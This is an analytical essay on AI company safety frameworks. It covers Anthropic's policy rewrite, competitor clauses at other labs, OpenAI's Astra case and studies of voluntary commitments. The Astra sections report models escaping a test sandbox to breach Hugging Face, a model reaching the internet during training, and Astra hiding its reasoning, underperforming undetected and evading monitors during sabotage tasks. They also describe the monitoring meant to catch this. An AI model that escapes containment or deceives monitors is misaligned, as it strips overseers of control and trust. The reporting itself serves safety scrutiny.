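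Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and the general promise to pause. The table compares the old policy with the new one.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic does not train or release the model | No general duty to stop |
| Rivals have weaker safeguards | Anthropic starts from strict requirements and may lower them | Anthropic starts from its existing safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
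| Theft of model weights by states | Protection required at higher capability levels | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | First duties apply when a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Duties apply when AI doubles the pace of progress |
| Reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

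Anthropic withdrew its promise of stronger protections for more dangerous future models. Williams and Freund note that it did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It promised to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors did.

Those stronger protections became recommendations for the industry. For example, Anthropic thinks every developer whose AI can greatly accelerate research should be able to make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. But it says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

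In place of the old promise, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic says the goals are ambitious but achievable, and are not hard commitments. It grades its own progress. One goal was to build a system for finding jailbreaks that could match everyone taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company achieved this in October 2026, about three months early. This is some evidence that a goal can motivate a company without a threat to stop its work, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result.

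The new risk reports must cover every released model and some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. In them, Anthropic must say how large the remaining risks are and whether the benefits justify them. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that competitors already create similar risks, it must also say what it knows about those competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. In that situation, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

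The other main addition was external review, which Anthropic required only when a report met two conditions. The report had to cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that met the new threshold for automating AI research, and it had to omit so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic has used outside reviewers more often than this rule requires, and METR later reviewed part of one report.

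### Promises that depend on competitors

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also contains an appendix on competitors, in which Anthropic still promises to delay its models, but only in two situations.

In the first, Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is under control. But the duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it were six months ahead and its competitors kept working, the delay would last at most about six months.

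In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to developing one, can make that argument about its own systems. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if it has to.

Under another clause, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, but Anthropic will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

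In terms of the game, Anthropic promises to hold back if B can't go ahead yet or if B is also being careful. If B is close behind and careless, which is the case that worries people most, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

The two promises also require Anthropic to know a lot about its competitors' unreleased models and private safeguards. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Without an outside body that could inspect all the companies, each could sincerely believe that the others were going ahead, and none of the promises would take effect.

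### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argues that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe. It says the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's models create a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year and its competitors' models create 4 percent, for a total of about 5 percent. If Anthropic paused, its 1 percent would disappear, but its competitors might become less careful without its research and example. The pause would increase the total risk if their share rose to 5.5 percent, but reduce it if their share rose only to 4.5 percent. With these figures, Anthropic's argument works only if its absence would increase its competitors' risk by more than a quarter.

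Nobody has measured this effect. A pause also wouldn't close the company. It would still have its researchers and existing models, so it could keep doing at least some safety research. But in a long pause it would probably lose customers, income and access to the most advanced models to study.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite, only one of which was about what a single company could achieve.

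The first reason was that the tests had not given clear answers. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would alert other companies and governments to the danger. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

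The second reason was political. Anthropic had expected governments to act as the evidence grew, but the US government prioritized growth and competitiveness instead.

The third reason was that one company might be unable to reach the highest levels of protection alone. A RAND report on the security of model weights says that nobody can currently meet its top standard, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and that meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

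Holden Karnofsky, who made the case for if-then commitments in 2024, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. His account of the old policy's effects inside the company is more interesting than the argument about competition.

Karnofsky thought the policy had worked well for ASL-3. Making a model resistant to jailbreaks takes work from many teams with other priorities, including the engineers who run the product and the staff who help customers whose harmless requests get blocked. A public goal backed by the company's leaders got those teams to cooperate. He believed Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without a policy very like this one.

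But people at Anthropic understood the next level to require protection against theft by states, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need this within two years. Karnofsky saw no realistic way to achieve it in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that it would have a similar effect. Staff could gamble on solutions that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the models would take longer than expected to reach the threshold.

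This put pressure on the people assessing the models. Everyone knew that declaring a model over the threshold could do the company enormous damage, and Karnofsky thought the public would gain little. He felt strong pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the safeguards would be good enough. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he did not want it to keep working under that pressure.

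The invented biology rule from the first section shows how this can happen. Suppose the volunteers using the model get 51 percent of the steps right, just over the 50 percent threshold, and acting on that result means stopping work for a year. Somebody will suggest that the markers were too generous or that one task was unusually easy. These objections may be honest and even correct. But nobody would look as hard for errors if the score were 49 percent, so the remaining errors will mostly favour the company.

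Karnofsky's remedy was to separate the assessment from the penalty. Staff can more easily admit that a model is dangerous if the admission does not automatically stop the company. But the admission then matters only if somebody acts on it.

He also disagreed that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. In the game above, both companies prefer holding back together to going ahead together, but Karnofsky thought some developers not far behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. Suppose B scores 3 when both go ahead and 2 when both hold back, perhaps because it thinks the danger is exaggerated. B would then refuse even a fair agreement that both sides could enforce. If Karnofsky is right about those developers, the promises in Anthropic's appendix are unlikely to get them to hold back, and only a law or a change of mind could.

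### Was the promise ever binding?

Many people had thought the policy was a binding promise to pause, even if Anthropic had to do so alone. Critics of the rewrite recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as a firm commitment, and some said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples, but he accepted that people could easily have got this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

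Anthropic could point out that earlier versions of the policy contained exceptions and that it had repeatedly said the policy would change. But readers could reasonably have expected it to change the details and keep the promise to pause, the one rule that gave those details force. Putting an exception in a footnote is also a poor way to tell people that the main text is conditional.

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, as writing that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. He asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. One reader asked in reply where he had said so in advance.

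The old policy had some effect. According to Karnofsky and Anthropic, it led the company to build better protection against biological misuse, which Anthropic applied in 2025 before it had proof of danger. The promise changed what the company did when the safeguards were difficult but possible, but it failed when compliance would probably have meant stopping.

Mowshowitz is similarly severe about the new version in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". Taken literally, this is wrong, since Anthropic commits to publishing risk reports, protecting employees who report violations and paying for a yearly outside check that it has followed its procedures. But Mowshowitz has a point that these rules bind Anthropic only weakly, because its board can amend any of them after consulting the Trust, just as it could amend the old ones.

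Mowshowitz also discusses another critic's reply to Karnofsky, which is that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure an ability honestly when the result might force it to pause, then self-regulation has failed, even if the company deserves some credit for noticing. This seems to me the best objection to the rewrite. If Anthropic's own assessors were under pressure, it could have given the assessment to an outside body and kept the promise to pause. Anthropic replied that no established organisations did this kind of review. That was a fair reason for delay in February 2026, but not a permanent one.

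Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a promise to pause attracts public attention and perhaps regulators, whereas few people will notice a long report that finds the risk too high and justifies a release anyway. But Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so as they studied the policy, they came to think less had been lost than it seemed.

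They then compared Anthropic's three options. It could keep the promise and pause, but fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why, and offer something else. They preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

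There are good reasons to revise a rule openly rather than quietly ignore it. When a company quietly ignores a rule, the public and lawmakers go on believing that the rule protects them, and the company's own staff learn not to take its other rules seriously. After an open revision, everyone at least knows that the protection is gone. Karnofsky made the related point that regulators might now conclude that they could not leave the matter to the companies.

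But being open about the change doesn't replace the protection the promise gave. Williams and Freund themselves thought that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as keeping a minimum number of staff on its safety goals or requiring board approval before it released models above a certain level. Neither would have put it far behind its competitors. They also pointed out that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation than it had so far.

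They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A panel found in July 2026 that all four leading developers had weakened their promises, which gives this worry some support. But Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made their safeguards depend on competitors a year before Anthropic's rewrite, so they can't have been following its example.

### Four revisions and a pause

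Anthropic revised the new policy four times in its first five months. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made it explicit that the company could pause even when the policy did not require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers, which slightly reduced management's control. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

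Version 3.4 followed in July and required Anthropic to disclose every cut in the public version of a risk report. It also let Anthropic share the uncut report with as few as 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary security clearance. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to circulate more widely as the company grew. It still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December 2026.

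The threshold for automating AI research proved especially hard to write. Anthropic's test is whether AI doubles the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

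Version 3.4 dealt with a less obvious case, in which progress would have slowed to half its usual rate but AI systems doing research keep it steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway improvement. That makes sense for this purpose, but it also means Anthropic could depend very heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

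*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic first told investors it might imminently meet the threshold, then announced on 10 November 2026 that it had. The company based the announcement on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. As Zinner says, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

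The distinction could affect what Anthropic has to do, because meeting the threshold triggers measures including keeping full records of its AI development, using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour, and publishing a risk report that at least one outsider reviews. The policy requires a delay only if Anthropic also has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show strong safeguards that it does not yet match.

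The same finding would probably have had much greater consequences under the old policy. That policy used almost the same test, two years of progress in one year, for the higher of its two thresholds on AI research. According to Karnofsky, people understood that threshold to require protection against theft by states. Without that protection, Anthropic would have had to stop.

Anthropic removed the duty to pause less than nine months before it was likely to matter. Critics can fairly say that the company dropped the rule because it was about to apply. But Anthropic was open about the timing, saying in February that it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached the higher levels.

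Anthropic still paused releases after dropping its promise. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He also disclosed a delay in training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). OpenAI had paused training of its own that year.

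Amodei still called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wanted companies to slow down and proposed laws that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei tends to assert rather than argue that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters because whether Anthropic stops now depends mainly on what Amodei believes.

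The November pause supports the case for flexible rules, because Anthropic held back its models when it thought this was necessary, even though it had dropped its promise to pause. But a pause that was never promised is harder to rely on, because outsiders can't tell from the policy when it should end, and Anthropic could end it at any time without breaking any rule.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. If investors don't punish a delay, then in the game, going ahead alone may be worth less than 4 and holding back alone more than 1. However, one day's trading is weak evidence, and Anthropic paused from a strong position. Investors might react very differently if a company struggling to catch up did the same.

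### Competitor clauses at other companies

Google DeepMind's rules also depend on its competitors. In version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025, it wrote that some safeguards do much less good if only one company applies them. It therefore described them as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Anthropic took nearly the same position a year later but gave more detail about what it would do in different situations. Google DeepMind did not say how many competitors would have to fall short, or by how much, before it changed its own safeguards.

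Meta built the comparison into its threshold. Under its "uniquely enable" test, described in the previous section, a competitor's release can take Meta's model back below the threshold. Meta would not have to invoke an exception or announce weaker safeguards, because the danger would have disappeared under its definition. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a model does little good when an equally dangerous one is available. But two companies using this test could each point to the other's model and conclude that neither had to act.

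OpenAI has the most explicit clause. It wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

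The duty to tell the public is the most useful of these conditions because it prevents OpenAI from making the change quietly, and outsiders can see whether it has complied. The others depend largely on OpenAI's own judgement. The third may also be easy to satisfy, since once one dangerous model is on the market, a second can always seem to add little risk.

The fourth condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it would only slow one down. Suppose safeguards range from 0 to 10, OpenAI's are at 8, and a competitor releases a similar model with safeguards at 2. OpenAI could go down to 3 and still be more protective than the competitor. Other companies with the same clause could then do the same. All of them would have kept their word, but one careless release would have lowered the standard across most of the industry by more than half.

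## What happened when an OpenAI model reached the highest risk level?

Anthropic removed its duty to pause before any of its models had triggered it. OpenAI kept a similar duty in its Preparedness Framework, and in August 2026 it concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the framework's highest risk level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused some of its work and tightened its security, and 27 days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level, so the case is the best evidence so far of what a company does when the strictest rule in its framework applies.

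### What the top threshold requires

In OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a High model makes familiar kinds of attack easier or more common. The level above it, Critical, is for models that create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it is still developing a Critical model, even if it has no plans to release it.

A model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find unknown security flaws of every severity, and write working attacks on them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that a single group with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

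Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 there was no such standard, and the framework's appendix covers only High models. OpenAI said it had no Critical models yet and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### From the breach to the release

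In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was still dealing with the breach when the first worrying results on Astra came in.

- 7 August: OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It pauses any work on the model that does not yet meet new security controls.
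- 18 August: OpenAI says that it has paused some training for two weeks, that its largest planned training run is still on hold, and that it will revise the framework.
- 28 August: OpenAI restarts the large run.
- 1 September: OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release.
- 3 September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.
- 20 September: OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models until 1 October, after a model in training gains limited access to the internet.

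The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks. It might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tried the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

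### An accident below the threshold

The July breach happened where the framework's rules were weakest. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. For a High model, the framework requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", but a test may not count as deployment. The rules on this had already caused a dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework does require security controls during development, but these focus much more on keeping attackers out than on containing a model.

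Testing for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. The framework calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, to bring out its full abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the models in July were running with reduced safeguards for this reason. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach.

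OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model either. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring might have corrected that estimate.

### The case that the framework worked

OpenAI acted quickly on Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes test results from "the past few days" and a conclusion reached the night before. OpenAI did not wait for proof that the model was Critical, and no regulator ordered it to slow down. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026)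 reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns.

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. On 18 August, a "significant number" of other Astra projects were also waiting to move to more secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

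OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small piece of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

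This monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as OpenAI uses to run the models it monitors. Constantin called that "a fifth of the machine", which is too high because training also uses computing power to update the model. If 60 of every 100 units went to running a model and 40 to updating it, monitoring would add 12 units, not 20. That is still a lot for a company short of computing power, and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not publish a total, so outsiders can't tell how much it gave up.

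OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause in any of its four main posts on Astra. So a leading company slowed down alone, at least for a few weeks, six months after Anthropic dropped its promise to do so.

It is harder to say how much credit the framework deserves. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that the two-week pause had followed the Hugging Face incident, so an accident probably caused the best-known pause. But OpenAI had told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports much the same. The incident and the framework probably both contributed. The threshold's clearest effects began on 7 August, when OpenAI paused Astra projects with inadequate security and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

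### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI paused the activities on Astra that did not meet its new controls but continued with smaller training runs and tests. According to Forlini, the framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the threshold, and most readers of "halt further development" would expect a broader pause.

The framework's wording gives OpenAI a defence. The duty to halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and until 1 September OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out. For a model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards during development, which OpenAI added. But OpenAI had said in its compliance framework that it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out. If it had done so here, the duty to halt would have begun on 7 August.

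The halt also ends as soon as OpenAI has "specified" a Critical standard. OpenAI does not have to publish the standard or get outside approval for it. By 18 August, it had defined stricter security requirements and was applying the strictest of them to Astra, so it could argue that any project meeting them could continue. But that argument covers only the security half of the rule, which also requires safeguards.

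OpenAI said on 1 September that the safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious users from getting Astra's most dangerous help and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. This is the closest thing to a public standard for safeguards at the Critical level, but it gives no figure for how robust or rapid they must be.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient in the same post, so Astra was never officially both Critical and without adequate safeguards. OpenAI may simply have finished both assessments at the same time, and it had already applied extra controls for weeks. But this rule lets a company control how long the halt lasts if it can choose when to make the rating.

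OpenAI had a good reason not to stop everything. A complete halt would have prevented it from measuring Astra's capabilities and training the model to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also says it moved safety work to the new secure systems first. The rule seems stricter than OpenAI's application of it, but it doesn't clearly forbid what OpenAI did. A better rule would specify which work may continue during a halt.

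### Were the safeguards good enough?

OpenAI made its own judgment of Astra's safeguards 25 days after the first warning. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on it. He or his designee can also decide without the group. A committee of the board can reverse the decision, but no one outside the company has to agree to it.

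OpenAI had been strengthening its protections since February, when it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, so twenty-five days is less hasty than it sounds. It also let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work at first, with wider access for defenders to follow.

In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other filters to catch the 8.5 percent that got through, but outsiders cannot say whether that share is low enough, because the framework sets no pass mark. ailabwatch had made this complaint about the 2025 text in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, arguing that without a stated level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment".

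OpenAI also ran tests based on the Hugging Face breach, giving models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and the next accident may involve a different kind.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what its written reasoning reveals and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly in an evaluation, it could do so without being caught, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

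OpenAI's framework covers High or Critical models that can undermine their safeguards. One possible response it lists is to require a case for those safeguards that holds up despite this ability. OpenAI answered that Astra had evaded the monitors when told to, and was otherwise less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. Even if this is true, the case for release depended heavily on Astra not trying to evade the monitors, which is harder to check when a model can hide its reasoning. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the result, and it said it needed ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

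The incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. 日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site, reports OpenAI's timings in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The monitors detected the model's unauthorised connection within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. If this was one of the most serious alerts, that was much slower than the procedure OpenAI had announced in August. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days while it found the cause and added two independent barriers. It has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

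This incident casts doubt on OpenAI's decision to restart the large run on 28 August, since its barriers still had a gap about three weeks later. However, the monitoring worked as intended, whereas the model that escaped in July had not been monitored. Because the incident happened in training, it does not show that OpenAI was wrong to release Astra to customers.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

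In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the summary of the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had divided the work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI called the change streamlining ahead of its stock market listing.

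OpenAI rejected this account on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added OpenAI's reply.

In both accounts, different people lead the work on different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether this still amounts to a team. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. The July breach shows why someone should, since it combined hacking ability, models acting on their own and weak containment. OpenAI could answer that Jain and the Safety Advisory Group have that overview.

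The reorganisation did not violate the framework, which gives formal duties to the advisory group, the company's leaders and the board committee. There is also no public sign that it distorted the assessment of Astra, which gave the model the highest possible rating. But the advisory group relies on reports from other staff, so it matters whether those staff have enough time and independence to deliver bad news shortly before a release.

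### A rewrite that came too late

On 18 August, with Astra close to the top threshold, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. It had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and somebody had to write the missing standard. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was changing the rule because it had become inconvenient.

The stronger criticism is that OpenAI should have decided much earlier what a Critical model needed. It had treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February, six months before the warning about Astra, and the framework calls for a review at least once a year. In May, OpenAI (2026) was still describing the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of how it managed the most serious risks. OpenAI ended up making the decision while it had a Critical model waiting for release, which is when a company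 is most tempted to set a standard it can already meet. The invented biology company in the first section, by contrast, chose its 50 percent threshold before it tested anything.

OpenAI appears not to have published the rewritten framework by early December 2026. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version among its items from 7 October to 9 November. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains the company's safeguards at length, but OpenAI did not present it as the new framework.

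These documents still show fairly well what OpenAI wants to change. The 2025 framework asks fairly little of OpenAI until a model approaches a threshold. In September, OpenAI wrote that it should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, although OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star". If OpenAI adopts this as a rule, staff will have to justify continuing each run, whereas now runs continue by default until a test result gives staff a reason to stop.

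The November document divides a model's development and use into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's staff and public release, with a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think it can yet count on a model's training to prevent harm. When staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code, so its training and monitoring matter more. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is not good enough. Rules like these would have covered the model that broke into Hugging Face, whatever its risk rating.

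They do not settle what happens to the duty to halt. A review before each stage could replace that duty with a stricter requirement or with another judgement that OpenAI makes about itself. The answer also matters for biological weapons and AI that improves itself. In both areas, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt at the Critical level until it has specified a suitable standard, which the framework does not define.

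## Have companies kept the commitments they made?

The Astra case concerns one company applying one rule. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the White House began collecting in July 2023. The average score was 53 percent.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The commitments were too loosely worded to score directly, so the researchers turned 30 phrases from the text into yes-or-no questions. The promise to prioritise research on social risks, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point for each practice shown in its own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company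 and question. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest with their co-authors, attributing many of the disagreements to the commitments' vague wording.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic (80 percent), Google (77 percent) and Microsoft (73 percent). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13 percent), but it had signed only in July 2024 and had much less time than the others.

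The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45 percent. The first group's two extra months can't explain much of this gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect how the companies already operated, as well as whether they kept their commitments.

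Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. The researchers checked whether each company described its security practices for weights, had a programme for detecting insider threats, and limited access to the staff who needed it. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and NVIDIA, scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two points out of three, and only Anthropic mentioned an insider threat programme.

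A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with a low score may have acted without publishing what it did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did. They also have a better excuse for saying little about security than about most things, since a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. But at least one company earned each of the three points on model weights, so the others could probably have disclosed something. A few signatories largely don't develop models, so they may have had little to protect.

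The method can also overstate companies' compliance. Fourteen companies got full marks for marking AI-generated sound and images, many only because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers also accepted the claims in companies' documents as true. The true compliance rate could therefore be higher or lower than 53 percent.

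### The Seoul deadline

The central promise of the Seoul summit, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, was clearly worded and is easier to check. METR counted only twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories missed the deadline.

The count of "at most twelve" is generous because it includes xAI, which published only a draft in February. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) applied to "future models not currently in development", so it excluded every model the company was selling or building. xAI planned to release an updated version within three months but took six.

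### GPT-5.3-Codex and the "ambiguous" rule

It is harder to judge whether companies kept most of the promises in their frameworks than whether they met a publication date. The Midas Project, the watchdog group for which Gallagher writes, has compiled several disputes over these promises, including three about particular releases by OpenAI, Google and xAI. A group that looks for violations will tend to find them, so these cases can't show how common violations are. They are more useful for showing what companies do when a rule conflicts with a release.

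On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company treated as reaching the High threshold for cybersecurity in its framework. At that threshold, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to stop a model that acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by sabotaging their research or copying itself out of the company. Because the clause covers use by OpenAI's own staff, it could apply before the public has access to a model.

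OpenAI did not have these safeguards fully in place. It monitored how its staff used the model, but reviewed the model's actions only after they had happened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that such monitoring would not be adequate for the safeguards report the framework calls for.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating its own safety framework, and therefore California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on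 indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts.

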